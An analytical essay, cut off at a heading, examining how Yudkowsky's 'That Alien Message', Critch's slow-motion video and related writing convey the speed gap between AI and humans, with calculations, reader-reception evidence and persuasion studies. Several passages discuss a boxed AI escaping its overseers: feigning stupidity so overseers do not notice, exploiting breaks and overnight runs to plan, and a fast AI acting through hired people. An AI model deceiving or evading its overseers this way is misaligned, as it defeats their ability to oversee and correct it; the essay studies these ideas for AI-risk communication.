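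The most direct reply to this difficulty concerns how many steps have to happen in a row. To multiply two large grids of numbers, a machine can do all the individual multiplications at once and then add up the results in pairs. For grids 10,000 numbers wide, that takes about 15 steps. Two hundred of these grid multiplications take 3,000 steps, and at ten ticks a step the A100's clock would get through them in about 20 microseconds, a thousand times faster than in Erdil's example. No existing chip comes close, because a chip that fast would need separate circuits for every individual multiplication. A commenter who works on AI chips calculates that a model the size of GPT-3.5 would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, the A100's successor.

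Erdil answers that signals would then have too far to go. A single chip with enough circuits for a whole brain would cover about two square kilometres. Light needs about three microseconds to cross one kilometre, so the chip could take at most 300,000 steps a second, which is still 3,000 times the firing rate of a neuron. Even on Erdil's pessimistic assumptions, the physical limit is much closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000 than to the speed of a person talking.

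So the objection is a good one against inferring an existing AI's speed from its clock speed, but it is much weaker against the claim that far faster minds are possible. Erdil himself says he would probably agree that some AI system will do any given task ten to a hundred times faster than people, but he expects this to come from more computing power and better software.

### Measured speeds

A language model soon exceeded Erdil's limit of 50 tokens a second. Gwern Branwen's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay about the technology of 2025, cites a demonstration in which Llama, an open model with 70 billion parameters, produced 1,500 tokens a second. It ran on hardware from Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips. One of Erdil's commenters had suggested such chips as a way to get around the delay. Llama was smaller than the best models, so some of the speed came from accepting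 lower quality, as Erdil would expect.

At 1,500 tokens a second, a model writes about 450 times as fast as a person talks and 280 times as fast as a person reads, taking 240 words a minute as a normal reading speed. Branwen thinks models could get much faster. Engineers could run chips hotter, train models with fewer layers, or build a finished model's weights directly into the circuits. He would not be surprised if a programming task that took 1.5 seconds in the demonstration could take ten milliseconds. He distinguishes this super-fast intelligence from super-smart intelligence.

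| Speed ratio | Where it comes from | Outside time for one year on the fast side |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | Transistors against neurons | 3 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | Vinge; Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter | 32 seconds |
| 10,000 | Yudkowsky and Soares; Bostrom's teacup | 53 minutes |
| 450 | Llama at 1,500 tokens a second, against speech | 19 hours |
| 15 | Erdil's 50 tokens a second, against speech | 24 days |

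The last two rows measure writing, which is not the same as thinking. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a person sees at once, and a person may spend a morning on a sentence. The story's ratio of 61 billion is far higher than any in the table.

A better comparison would be how long a machine and a person take to solve the same hard problem. The best-known recent candidate comes from cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic says that the model took 60 hours and that the attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

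Dividing the reviewers' two years by the machine's 60 hours gives about 290, but this doesn't measure how much faster the machine thought. The reviewers never found the attack, so nobody knows how long they would have needed, and they were not working on HAWK around the clock. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says*, the 60 hours cover both developing and checking the attack, by several agents working together with limited human guidance, so they measure a team's time. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the blog A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, says the attack extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics. If that is right, the attack needed persistence more than a long chain of new ideas.

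Anthropic's second result is an attack on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES. According to a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), the researchers sent the model a last message of encouragement one night, asking for proper research instead of easy results, and the model then took three days and a billion tokens to refine the attack into the one they published.

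A billion tokens in three days is almost 3,900 a second. A person talking without a break would need nine and a half years to say that much, so the model produced text about 1,150 times as fast as a person speaks. Most of this was probably parallel work. At 50 tokens a second each, it would have taken 77 simultaneous streams. The figure shows how much a frontier model can write in three days of its overseers' time, but it is little evidence of how quickly the model follows a single line of thought.

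Those overseers also have to check the work. Even one model writing at 50 tokens a second produces text about nine times as fast as an overseer can read it, and the overseer also needs time to think about it.

The "time horizons" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, don't measure thinking speed. A time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a ten-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take skilled people ten hours, but it might take ten minutes or ten days to do each one. Horizons could keep growing even if every model ran at the same speed.

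### What the reader has to supply

The arguments make it easy to calculate how much time a fast mind would have, but they give almost no idea of what having that time would be like. Vinge gives his prisoner "a period of years" and then skips to the prisoner being free. Bostrom describes only a falling cup, which takes an afternoon at most for the fast mind. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky gives his AI 19,000 years, but uses them only to suggest that it might think of a quicker way to get its parcel.

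He came closest to filling the gap in a two-sentence passage in a footnote to the 2013 paper, where an AI that has taken over the world in four days complains that it had to wait "twenty thousand subjective years" for its proteins to arrive. He introduces the complaint as an implausibly human way of putting it.

Yudkowsky would not expect an argument to do more. In Horgan's interview with him, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he says that "nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience". He can explain a proof of Bayes's rule with diagrams, but to make readers feel what it is like to reason that way, he has to write about a character who does it. The arguments about speed are like the diagrams. Readers have to imagine for themselves who would wait for 19,000 years, how anyone would remember the plan, and what the overseers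 would look like in the meantime.

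## What does the fast side show that a speed ratio does not?

In June 2022 Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, suggested persuading people that AI could be dangerous by showing them a slow-motion film of other people. A commenter suggested two more ways to convey the gap in speed between humans and AI. The first was Robert Freitas's "sentience quotient", a scale that goes up by one for every tenfold increase in how much information a thing processes per second for its mass. Human brains score 13, and the upper limit is 50. The second was *That Alien Message*, which the commenter described as "told from the other side of the speed divide".

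### A bare number

The distance from 13 to 50 is 37 powers of ten, which few people can grasp. Everyday units help a little. In *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI*, a 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone converted the usual ratio of ten million into ten million years of AI experience for each year of human history. Ten million years is longer than most estimates of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

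Numbers are easy to argue with, which is their great advantage. Another person in that discussion started from the same ten million and supposed that engineers turn out to be 100,000 times worse than the brain at running its algorithms in parallel:

10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100

Even after this, a hundredfold speedup remains. Anyone who finds either figure too generous can substitute another and recalculate, which is harder to do with a story.

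### People in slow motion

Critch had spent about twelve years making the case for AI risk to people inside and outside universities. They often asked him for a single story of how things would go wrong, but he found that this worked badly. The listener would think of a way to avoid that particular disaster and go back to believing there was no risk, until Critch told another story.

Some invented figures show what is wrong with this response. Suppose a hostile AI has ten independent ways to take over, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one of them works is

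1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A perfect defence against one way would remove the risk only if there were no other way. If the listener finds such a defence against one of the ten, nine remain, and the chance that at least one works falls only to 61%.

Critch therefore starts with speed, which matters in many different stories, whether a single AI is in charge or a whole economy of them. He takes the usual ratio of ten million between the speeds of transistors and neurons and says that digital minds might one day see us roughly as we see plants or rocks. He then plays a greatly slowed video of people at a railway station and lets the listener watch for about half a minute. He asks the listener to imagine AIs making decisions and acting around these nearly motionless people for a year, which would be ten million years for the AIs.

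Critch had tried the argument on about thirty people and shown the video to about half of them. Everyone seemed more thoughtful after he compared humans to plants, and those who saw the video also spent considerably longer coming up with their own ideas about how things could go wrong. This is weak evidence, because Critch judged the reactions himself, he doesn't mention choosing at random who saw the video, and nobody heard a takeover story for comparison. The video also gave people half a minute of silence to think, which may have helped as much as the pictures. But Critch needed his listeners to think up disasters instead of ways to prevent them, and that is the change he noticed.

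The film also far understates the gap. Critch described it as slowed by about 100 times. A commenter worked out from the camera's 1,300 frames a second, played back at 50, that the real figure was 26, which would mean that the train took almost five seconds to stop instead of just over one. At a slowdown of ten million times, two minutes of film would cover 12 millionths of a second. Someone walking would move about 17 thousandths of a millimetre in that time, much less than the width of a hair, so the film would look like a still photograph. It would look the same at the story's 61 billion. One reader thought Critch's clip was already too close to a still image and suggested another, in which a running girl makes it easier to judge how slow everything is.

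Critch asked people to imagine both decisions and actions at ten million times human speed, and several commenters objected that motors and people would limit how quickly a fast mind could act. One pointed out that the energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so a drone flying 100 times as fast as usual would need at least 10,000 times the energy. The film shows this physical limit, though viewers can easily overlook it. The train moves as slowly as the passengers, and a robot on the platform would too.

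A commenter also objected that the video suggests a mind like ours, only faster. The commenter wanted examples of an AI that understands the world through quite different concepts, because that difference is part of what makes it hard to teach an AI what we value.

A third commenter doubted that the video would make people's judgement more accurate. Critch had called it an intuition pump, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a thought experiment designed to draw out an intuitive judgement. The commenter argued that the people who need an intuition pump are the least likely to notice that the physical world will hold a fast mind back, and that Critch should therefore add at least one concrete attack that an AI's speed would make possible but a human could not carry out.

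Someone replied that a very fast AI of only human ability could telephone thousands of people at once and give each its full attention. It could check its facts before every sentence and still seem to answer immediately. It could also earn money online, start a company and hire an employee to meet people and do physical work for it. The commenter who had asked for an example accepted that this was a real advantage, then began listing what might go wrong with using it to start a revolution. The discussion had returned to the flaws in one story, which Critch had been trying to get away from.

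### Something to do on the fast side

The phrase "the other side of the speed divide" doesn't quite distinguish the story from the film, because Critch's viewers are also on the fast side and see people as a fast mind would. Bostrom's readers are on the fast side too, watching a friend's teacup sink towards the carpet "like a comet" in the passage Milan quotes. Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights", also from 2008, is told from the slow side. A reader recommended it alongside Alicorn's longer version of Yudkowsky's story (2019), as a similar story from the other perspective.

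Critch's viewers and Bostrom's readers can only watch, but Yudkowsky gives the people on the fast side a puzzle, a reason to solve it and somebody to outwit. This also keeps the slow side interesting. One of Critch's commenters could not accept that a superintelligence would care about our atoms but not that we had created it. A film in which people barely move makes them easy to dismiss. The aliens in the story move even more slowly than the people on Critch's platform, but they control the stars, and humanity assigns psychologists to study them.

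### Ten years of work

Nobody has a feel for a ratio of 61 billion to one, but every adult has lived through a decade and has some idea of what people can get done in one. Physicists went from discovering nuclear fission to testing a bomb in about six and a half years. For the overseers, that is about three milliseconds at the story's ratio, or about twenty seconds at ten million to one.

Yudkowsky fills the decades in his story with work that readers can recognise. After the second grid arrives, one group of physicists isolate themselves and look only at its first 32 rows. They write down equations that seem elegant to them, then find that the equations also predict the other 224 rows quite well. A small industry grows up to guess the laws still missing.

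A plain sentence can also turn a ratio into an amount of work, as Bostrom's does when it describes a thousand years of intellectual work done in a working day. Other people draw on their listeners' own experience. One of Critch's commenters got the idea across to a friend who also used to play StarCraft, a strategy game, by describing an opponent that gets the most out of every unit and every mineral. In *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI*, someone recommended watching speedruns, in which players finish a video game as quickly as they can. These comparisons are quicker than a story, but they leave out anyone who doesn't play video games.

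The comparison with ten human years is flawed because readers know what a whole civilization does in that time. An early critic of the story wrote that if you uploaded Einstein to a very fast computer and gave him one picture every decade, he would "just go mad and die". Yudkowsky's physicists have students, rivals and other things to look at. Readers who apply their sense of a decade's progress to a single fast program unknowingly credit it with the work of several billion people. A bare speed ratio is less likely to cause this mistake because it describes only time.

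### Looking for a way out

People who heard Critch's takeover story thought about it as the AI's guards would. "That Alien Message" puts readers on the side of the confined humans before anyone mentions escape. Yudkowsky's narrator says that persuading the aliens isn't difficult, but "we've got to be very careful".

Readers who imagine themselves as the prisoners use objections to improve the plan, with the same cleverness that Critch's listeners used to dismiss his stories. The thought "but they would notice" would reassure a guard, but to a prisoner it is a problem to solve, and the people in the story solve it by pretending to be stupid. The odds also favour the prisoners, because they need only one of their ten ways to work.

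Guards have to block every way out, because a prisoner needs only one. Most of Critch's listeners would probably have agreed with that and still gone on blocking the ways out one at a time. Looking for a way out oneself is different from agreeing that there may be many, and of everything the inversion conveys, this experience is the hardest to replace with a statement.

Yudkowsky does most of the planning himself, however, and covers the escape in a few lines, so readers have little time to make their own plans and may remember just one route. After reading *That Alien Message*, one commenter went straight back to thinking like a guard and suggested X-raying mail for beakers and guarding the jelly on which biologists grow bacteria as closely as plutonium. Someone else had to explain that the parcel was only the first idea Yudkowsky had thought of.

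### Waiting

Yudkowsky had already built the main objection to Critch's video into his plot, where the humans spend most of the half-billion years waiting for the aliens' laboratories and post. Many stories about speed leave out this waiting. The person who started the 2023 discussion offered two comparisons, superheroes such as the Flash and characters who can stop time, as in Nicholson Baker's novel *The Fermata*. These stories also put the audience on the fast side, but the heroes' bodies speed up along with their minds, so they can walk around a frozen world and rearrange it. Yudkowsky's humans think fast but cannot act directly on the aliens' world, which is much closer to the position of a boxed mind.

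From inside the box, slow mail is a nuisance that the fast thinkers can plan around. It saves the overseers only if something else happens first, such as their becoming suspicious or turning off the computer, and they have at most three days for that. No story is needed to point out that thinking faster doesn't make the mail arrive sooner. Critch's commenters made much the same point in a line or two, usually as a reason to be less afraid.

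The wait is miserable mostly because the story puts humans in the box. One reader asked what the frozen people represented, and another replied that Yudkowsky needed some way to keep society much the same for millions of years. A real AI doesn't have to contain anything like them. A program can wait for its next input without getting old or bored, and its developers can stop it and start it again. *Superintelligence 5* mentions two other ways a fast mind might cope with a slow world, which are to be very tiny or to be virtual. Yudkowsky's humans are virtual from the beginning, and the tiny machines at the end give them the other remedy. The wait shows that the outside world sets a limit, but it doesn't show that an AI would find the limit painful.

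### While the overseers are at lunch

The aliens spend half an hour answering what seem to be innocent questions before they give the box access to their internet. They may be gullible, but nobody would call them slow. Ordinary pauses are enough to give a fast mind a great deal of time:

| Overseers' delay | At 100 to 1 | At 10 million to 1 | At the story's 61 billion to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second before replying | 1 minute 40 seconds | 116 days | 1,930 years |
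| A five-minute break | 8 hours 20 minutes | 95 years | 580,000 years |
| Overnight, 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. | 67 days | 18,000 years | 111 million years |

The first column is the most useful for readers who doubt the larger ratios. Some of Critch's commenters rejected a ratio of ten million but considered a hundred plausible, and one thought his argument still mostly worked at a hundred. Even at that speed, a mind left running overnight has more than two months to prepare for the morning.

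Careful overseers give a fast machine more time to prepare than hasty ones do. If a committee spends a week deciding whether to connect the box to the internet, a mind running at a hundred times human speed has almost two years to think about what the committee will ask.

The committee could pause the program during its discussions. Yudkowsky's aliens never do this, and a reader who has followed the story from the humans' side may not think of it. The speed ratio matters only while the program is running. A chatbot normally does no thinking between its user's messages, so it gains nothing when the user takes a long lunch, whereas an agent with an unfinished task can work all night.

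One of Critch's commenters offered a particularly effective comparison that involves no aliens. The commenter asked people to imagine a war, or a competition between two firms, in which one side gets only four days a year but can discuss its plans in a very secure room. That is a ratio of about 90 to one. Another commenter hoped that humans could protect themselves by meeting where no electronics could overhear them. The comparison shows that such a room would help, but would hardly make up for losing the other 361 days.

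A reader of Yudkowsky's story has suggested a shorter version that still puts humans on the fast side. An organisation like NASA controls a distant robot and can send it one command a month, but a month for us is a thirtieth of a second for the aliens around the robot, a ratio of about 79 million. The robot moves no faster than the aliens do, but the agency has a month to discuss each movement. This version shows that a fast mind with a slow body can still have the advantage, because it can think about each movement for as long as it likes. Critch's film can't show this, and Yudkowsky leaves it mostly implicit.

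### The overseers from outside

The aliens have some reason to be confident, because the box they are watching is slowly learning to say "rock" and has done nothing alarming. Readers know that the people inside are putting on an act so that the aliens don't "catch on to their mistake".

If a harmless box and a scheming one would behave in the same way, the overseers can't tell which they have by watching it. If they start out thinking the odds are ten to one in favour of harmless, they should still think so after a year of lessons.

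Speed makes the act easier to keep up. In ordinary conversation, a quick answer is usually unrehearsed, and a liar who takes too long gives himself away. The people in the box could spend more than half a million years rehearsing a reply that the aliens receive five minutes after asking. They can also seem slow-witted just by waiting before they answer.

Most of the effect doesn't depend on speed, though. Another of Critch's commenters imagined apes debating whether to create humans. The apes worry that humans might get the bananas at the very top of the tree, or attract leopards to the colony and then hide. They decide that everything will be fine if they can contain the humans or get them to share ape values. Readers can see how short the apes' list of dangers is, even though no character in the story thinks faster than an ape.

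Yudkowsky has also tried to put the whole idea in a sentence or two. In a 2023 magazine article, he asked readers to picture an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speed and at first confined to computers, in a world of creatures it sees as very stupid and very slow. He contrasted this with the image of a bookish thinker sending malicious emails from inside the internet. His short version keeps the story's speed, confinement and slow-witted overseers, but the fast civilization is now alien and the slow creatures are human. Readers are told how the fast side sees things, whereas the story puts them on that side.

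Putting the reader among the prisoners has the same drawback that Critch's commenter found in the video. Slow-motion film may suggest a mind that is human but faster, and Yudkowsky's story goes further because its fast minds are human. He knew of this risk, and warned in his 2008 chapter on AI that people automatically put themselves in the place of anything described as an intelligence, and then feel able to predict what it will do when they know nothing about how it works. The story relies on the same habit. Readers can fairly safely use it to judge what a fast mind could do, if they assume that the mind is at least as capable as the people in the box, but they can't use it to judge what such a mind would want. Those who hope the escape succeeds have supplied the motive themselves.

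## What evidence is there that readers took in the point about speed?

The earliest record of how people read *That Alien Message* is its comment thread, which began the day the story appeared and continued for years. Nobody asked the commenters what they had understood, so someone who wrote only about evidence may well have noticed the slow aliens too. A few commenters make use of the difference in speed, which is a better sign that they took it in.

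The best evidence came from a commenter called RI, who asked how moral it would be to make half a billion years of sentient minds think and act as "three days of awkward-tentacled, primitive rock fans would wish". RI had compared the two timescales and raised a worry that Yudkowsky leaves out of the story, that serving the overseers' convenience for a few days could take up an immense length of the boxed minds' lives. Yudkowsky replied that it would be immoral, and that a friendly AI should not be a person. However, RI already agreed with him about the danger of boxed minds and credited the story only with making it clearer.

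When a newcomer asked whether the Earth people were collectively the AI, another commenter, Ben Jones, replied that this was close, but that the Earth people are only "a fraction as smart/quick as a Bayesian proto-AI". He was right about intelligence, since Yudkowsky meant the Earth people as a minimum for how smart such an AI would be. If "quick" refers to thinking speed, Jones had it backwards, because the story exaggerates the speed difference. Its speed ratio is about 6,000 times the ratio between transistors and neurons.

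A third commenter had nightmares from the last part of the story and had only just worked out where they came from. This reader thought a superintelligent AI might find it safer to eliminate its hosts than to cooperate with them, but still expected things to go reasonably well. The reader expected the gap in "intelligence / time scale" to widen gradually, so that by the time an AI could get rid of us, we would obviously be no threat to it. The difference in time had stayed with this reader, who, like Jones, joined speed and intelligence with a slash, as if they were a single advantage.

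Other people could miss the difference in speed by stopping early, because Yudkowsky doesn't mention the aliens' clock until about nine-tenths of the way through. Dirkjan Ochtman stopped paying attention at the first sentence because he thought an average IQ of 140 was impossible, having overlooked the words "on our scale". The reader who gave up three quarters of the way through must have stopped near the end of the interlude about evidence, and went back only because of another comment. Someone else asked Yudkowsky to move the moral to the end, fearing that many people would take it for the end of the story and leave thinking the story was "crummy" and incomplete. Anyone who left there would have read a good deal about Einstein without learning that the overseers were slow.

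We can't tell how many readers stopped early. A reply to the suggestion said it was obvious that more was coming. But because Yudkowsky put the surprise late, readers who stopped before it missed it, and they are also the least likely to comment.

Most of the longer arguments in the thread are about topics other than speed, such as how much anyone could infer from three frames of video, whether a box could hold a superintelligence, and whether an AI would be conscious.

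### How people remembered the story

In 2012, LessWrong members were rereading Yudkowsky's old posts in order. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* reproduced a summary of the story from the community's wiki. Like Yudkowsky's index entry from June 2008, the summary discusses evidence but not the slower clock.

This omission is probably not independent evidence that the community had forgotten about speed. The wiki's summary makes the same points as the author's in much the same order, so whoever wrote it most likely adapted it from his. If so, the omission only shows what the author thought his story was about, which we already knew.

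The summary's last sentence compares the physicists' feat to the first human ever to see an apple fall realising "on the instant" that the apple accelerates at a constant rate. In the story, people take decades to make the corresponding discovery, which would seem instant only to the aliens. The writer of the summary had slipped back into the aliens' point of view, from which fast thinking looks like sudden insight and the work behind it is hidden.

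People who were already discussing speed remembered the story differently. In the 2023 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of speed mismatches, one person called Yudkowsky's story, then almost fifteen years old, "quite memorable" and offered it as "more a partial analogy" than a realistic depiction. A commenter on Critch's slow-motion video had brought it up in the same way a year earlier.

Memory researchers distinguish free recall, in which people report whatever comes to mind, from cued recall, in which a question or hint prompts them. The wiki summary is a bit like free recall, and it describes the story as being about evidence. The two forum comments are more like cued recall. They show that at least two readers remembered the difference in speed when the subject came up, but not how many other readers of those discussions knew the story and didn't think of it.

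GreaterWrong, another website that carries LessWrong's posts, lists more than 200 later posts and comments that link to *That Alien Message*. Only three appear under titles about thinking speed: a 2014 post called "Speed superintelligence?", Critch's post about the videos, and the 2023 discussion. About a dozen appear under titles about induction, data or deciphering messages, and roughly as many under titles about keeping an AI in a box or a simulation.

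Titles are a crude guide, since people can discuss speed in an open thread or under a post about something else. The list is better evidence of how widely the story spread. Ten of LessWrong's welcome threads for newcomers, from the end of 2011 to January 2017, link to it, so many people must have come across it as recommended reading, with no hint that it dealt with speed.

### How readers handled large numbers

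A reader can understand that the aliens are slow without grasping how slow. People in the thread misjudged the speed ratio, and they also made mistakes with other large numbers, even when calculating carefully.

Gwern Branwen, who later wrote the essay on fast language models, was answering a question about what it is worth to learn more from the same data. He imagined two rivals who each receive one bit a day. One of them can rule out half of the remaining hypotheses with each bit, and the other only a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, he wrote, the better learner needs about 20 days and the worse one 49. The correct figures can be found by asking how many times one must halve a billion, or multiply it by three quarters, to get down to one:

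log(10⁹) ÷ log(2) ≈ 30 days

log(10⁹) ÷ log(4/3) ≈ 72 days

Branwen's 20 and 49 are right for a million hypotheses, but the figures he gives for a trillion are right for a billion. The error hardly affects his point, because the better learner needs only ten more days to handle a thousand times as many hypotheses. A thousandfold error in the story's ratio would be serious. At 61 million to one, half a billion years for the humans would be more than eight years for the aliens, long enough for someone to notice what the box was doing.

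The two rivals Branwen describes also show how a reader can see a race in the story without noticing the difference in thinking speed. The better learner wins by days or weeks, but both could be thinking equally fast, because the advantage comes entirely from making better use of evidence.

About four years after the story appeared, a commenter called pnrjulius made a larger mistake. This reader had certainly noticed the aliens' slowness, having put it at a factor of a billion, but doubted that AI would improve quickly. The commenter argued that computers of the time had perhaps a thousandth of a human's intelligence, and that if this doubled every year, they would match one human in ten years, a thousand humans in twenty, and the whole of civilization in a thousand years.

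The first two figures are right. The third should be about 43 years, because going from a thousand people to seven billion takes only 23 more doublings. A thousand doublings would multiply the starting figure by roughly 10³⁰¹, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This reader had taken in a story about enormous spans of time and used one of its ratios in conversation, but still had no feel for what repeated doubling does.

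Words such as million, billion and trillion probably make this worse, because they make the numbers sound close together. On a one-metre ruler that runs from zero to a billion, a million is one millimetre from the start.

Readers can also understand a figure without caring about it. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment that Anil Menon and his colleague Zhang ran in March 2024. They told three randomly chosen groups that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. People given an imminent date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one.

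People easily understand the difference between 2026 and 2060, so poor number sense can't explain that result. AI's arrival date isn't a speed ratio, and people may have firmer views about their own jobs than about a confined AI. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that explaining the number more clearly would be enough to change how anyone feels about it.

### What experiments on other stories can tell us

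No published experiment appears to have tested Yudkowsky's story. Research on other stories can show which effects are plausible, though much of it measures readers' concern or sympathy rather than their understanding.

Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation". *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* (2026) follows Green and Brock in describing it as immersion that involves attention, imagery and emotional engagement. It also cites a meta-analysis by Braddock and Dillard, which pooled many earlier experiments, as evidence that stories affect people's beliefs and intentions.

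The reader with the nightmares had clearly been transported. But a general finding that stories change beliefs doesn't show which belief this one changed. Readers could have changed their views on evidence, AI boxing or speed, or on none of these. In 2024, a commenter on a post about the animated version of *That Alien Message* called it a "really fun short story, and a really bad analogy for AI risk", citing computing power rather than speed.

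Putting people inside a situation seems to make it feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had participants write stories about their own lives under a different policy future, with an AI system helping to complete the text. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding, and the other, with 894, was about protecting satellites from hackers. In each, some participants instead read an expert's short account of the same risk, and others wrote with the AI about an unrelated subject.

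People who wrote about their own lives felt closer to the risk than readers of the expert's account did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. A difference of 0.36 means that the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of the readers did. Compared with people who had written about something unrelated, the differences were 0.80 and 0.90.

Subtracting one comparison from the other suggests that reading the expert's account, a good plain description, had an effect of 0.44 in the first experiment and 0.52 in the second, which is over half of the total effect. The personal story added to the effect of the description.

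Ashkinaze and colleagues report that, when people wrote with an AI, the AI mostly supplied concrete detail and the participants supplied emotion and a first-person point of view. Similarly, Yudkowsky supplies the detail in his story, and his readers add their own ingenuity. So the story plausibly gives readers a better sense of the fast side than a ratio of speeds could.

However, participants in the satellite experiment imagined themselves as people whom a risk might harm, while Yudkowsky puts his readers in the place of the risk. Readers who feel close to the people in the box may find it easier to imagine having a million years to plan, but they may also come to think of a boxed mind as decent and its grievance as reasonable. We can't tell from the experiment which effect is stronger.

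How much readers trust the people in a story can depend on how it is told. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) reports an experiment with 198 people in which stories built mainly from scenes earned an average trust rating of 3.64 out of 5, against 3.26 for stories built mainly from themes. The difference is small, and the participants were learning about their neighbours' views. If the effect carries over to Yudkowsky's story, the slow opening may do more to put readers on humanity's side than the compressed half-billion years at the end, which show the speed.

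His story also lacks a focus on an individual victim, a feature that helped in a study of AI risks specifically. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports on research that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. Her team wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, each in two versions, one focused on an individual victim. The most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, although it was set in a hypothetical future and the others came from news reports.

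Yudkowsky doesn't name any of the crew or show the aliens being harmed. Judging by Ward's study, his story is probably a fairly weak way to raise concern about AI. It might still explain thinking speed well, but her team didn't measure that.

### Stories against arguments about AI

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, comes closest to comparing a story with an argument about AI risk. Field randomly gave each expert one of four texts. The first was an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell arguing that advanced AI may be hard to align with human aims. The second was Bill Joy's warning about new technologies in general. The third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article that mentioned no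 catastrophe.

The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no significant effect of the texts and no significant difference between them. Russell's excerpt was received best. One participant, asked what was most problematic about the reading, complained about "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to the claim that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would have human-level intelligence, so bare hardware comparisons can also annoy experts.

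Field's experiment was too small to show that stories are no better than arguments. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if the difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. The effect of personal stories in *The As-If Machine* was less than half as large. Field would have needed about 115 readers for each text to have the same chance of detecting an effect that small.

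The experts were also hard to persuade, with views they had formed over years. One of the nine statements was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 35% agreed with it before reading anything. A story like Yudkowsky's, in which the alien overseers would also have agreed but go days without noticing anything, should bear on that statement more than on most of the others, but none of Field's four texts was a story of that kind.

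Members of the public can change their minds about AI in one sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, people were more negative about AI's overall effect on society. The Bayes factor for this shift was about 147,000, meaning the answers were about 147,000 times more probable if views had shifted than if they had stayed the same.

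For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was about 37 to one. But Hou and colleagues asked everyone one set of questions before the reading and a different set after it, so some of the apparent loss of confidence might come from the second set. The result was inconclusive on whether humans could lose control of AI, the question nearest to the subject of Yudkowsky's story, so even a set of alarming articles doesn't reliably change readers' opinions on every topic it covers.

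The main experiment tested the effect of wording on another 718 people. They read ordinary articles about language models or recommendation systems, either in language that makes AI sound human or in an edited version that avoids it. The wording made little or no difference to their views on most questions. Yudkowsky's story puts actual humans in the AI's place, a far bigger change than replacing a few verbs, so the finding isn't evidence for or against that inversion. It does suggest that writers of plain explanations needn't worry much about saying that a fast machine "thinks".

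Two other attempts to measure persuasion are even less useful here, because neither asked anyone how much time a fast mind would have. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of a "small and scrappy" poll about arguments for AI risk, with results that were at first very confusing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended an event at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Afterwards, their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 70%, but people who choose to attend such an event are an unusual group.

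### A direct test

To test the inversion itself, an experimenter would have to change the point of view and as little else as possible. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* points out that this is difficult because characters, the order of events, the amount of detail and the prominence of clues often change together. Yudkowsky's story differs from a table of speed ratios in all these ways. If the story's readers understood more than the table's, we wouldn't know whether the cause was the fast-side point of view or the extra time they had spent with the subject.

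A fairer comparison would tell the same escape twice at the same length, once from inside the box and once from the aliens' laboratory. Both versions would mention the three days and the half-billion years. A third version would be a plain explanation of the same length, with the ratio worked out and some examples. About 115 readers for each version would give a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in *The As-If Machine*.

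To test whether readers took in the point about speed, an experimenter could describe a new case, in which a boxed mind thinks a thousand times as fast as its overseers, and ask how much time it has while they are out for an hour. The answer is about six weeks. Anyone with a calculator can find it, so the experimenter should ask for a quick guess and ask again a week later. Readers could also say what they would do before leaving the room. If more of those who read the story told from inside the box decided to pause the program first, they would have learned something about speed that they could use. These questions would be a better measure than general concern about AI, which can increase for many reasons.

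## How much of the story's force comes from something other than speed?

Anyone can test an intuition pump without running a months-long experiment on readers. Dennett, crediting Douglas Hofstadter, advises treating a thought experiment as a machine with several knobs and turning them one at a time. If the intuition disappears when you turn a knob, it depended on that knob's original setting.

Readers of *That Alien Message* come away feeling that a boxed mind could learn enough about its overseers to get out before they noticed. Yudkowsky makes every condition favour the people in the box. They are fast, numerous and very clever, they start with a mature science, and the aliens hardly pay attention.

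### Turning down the speed

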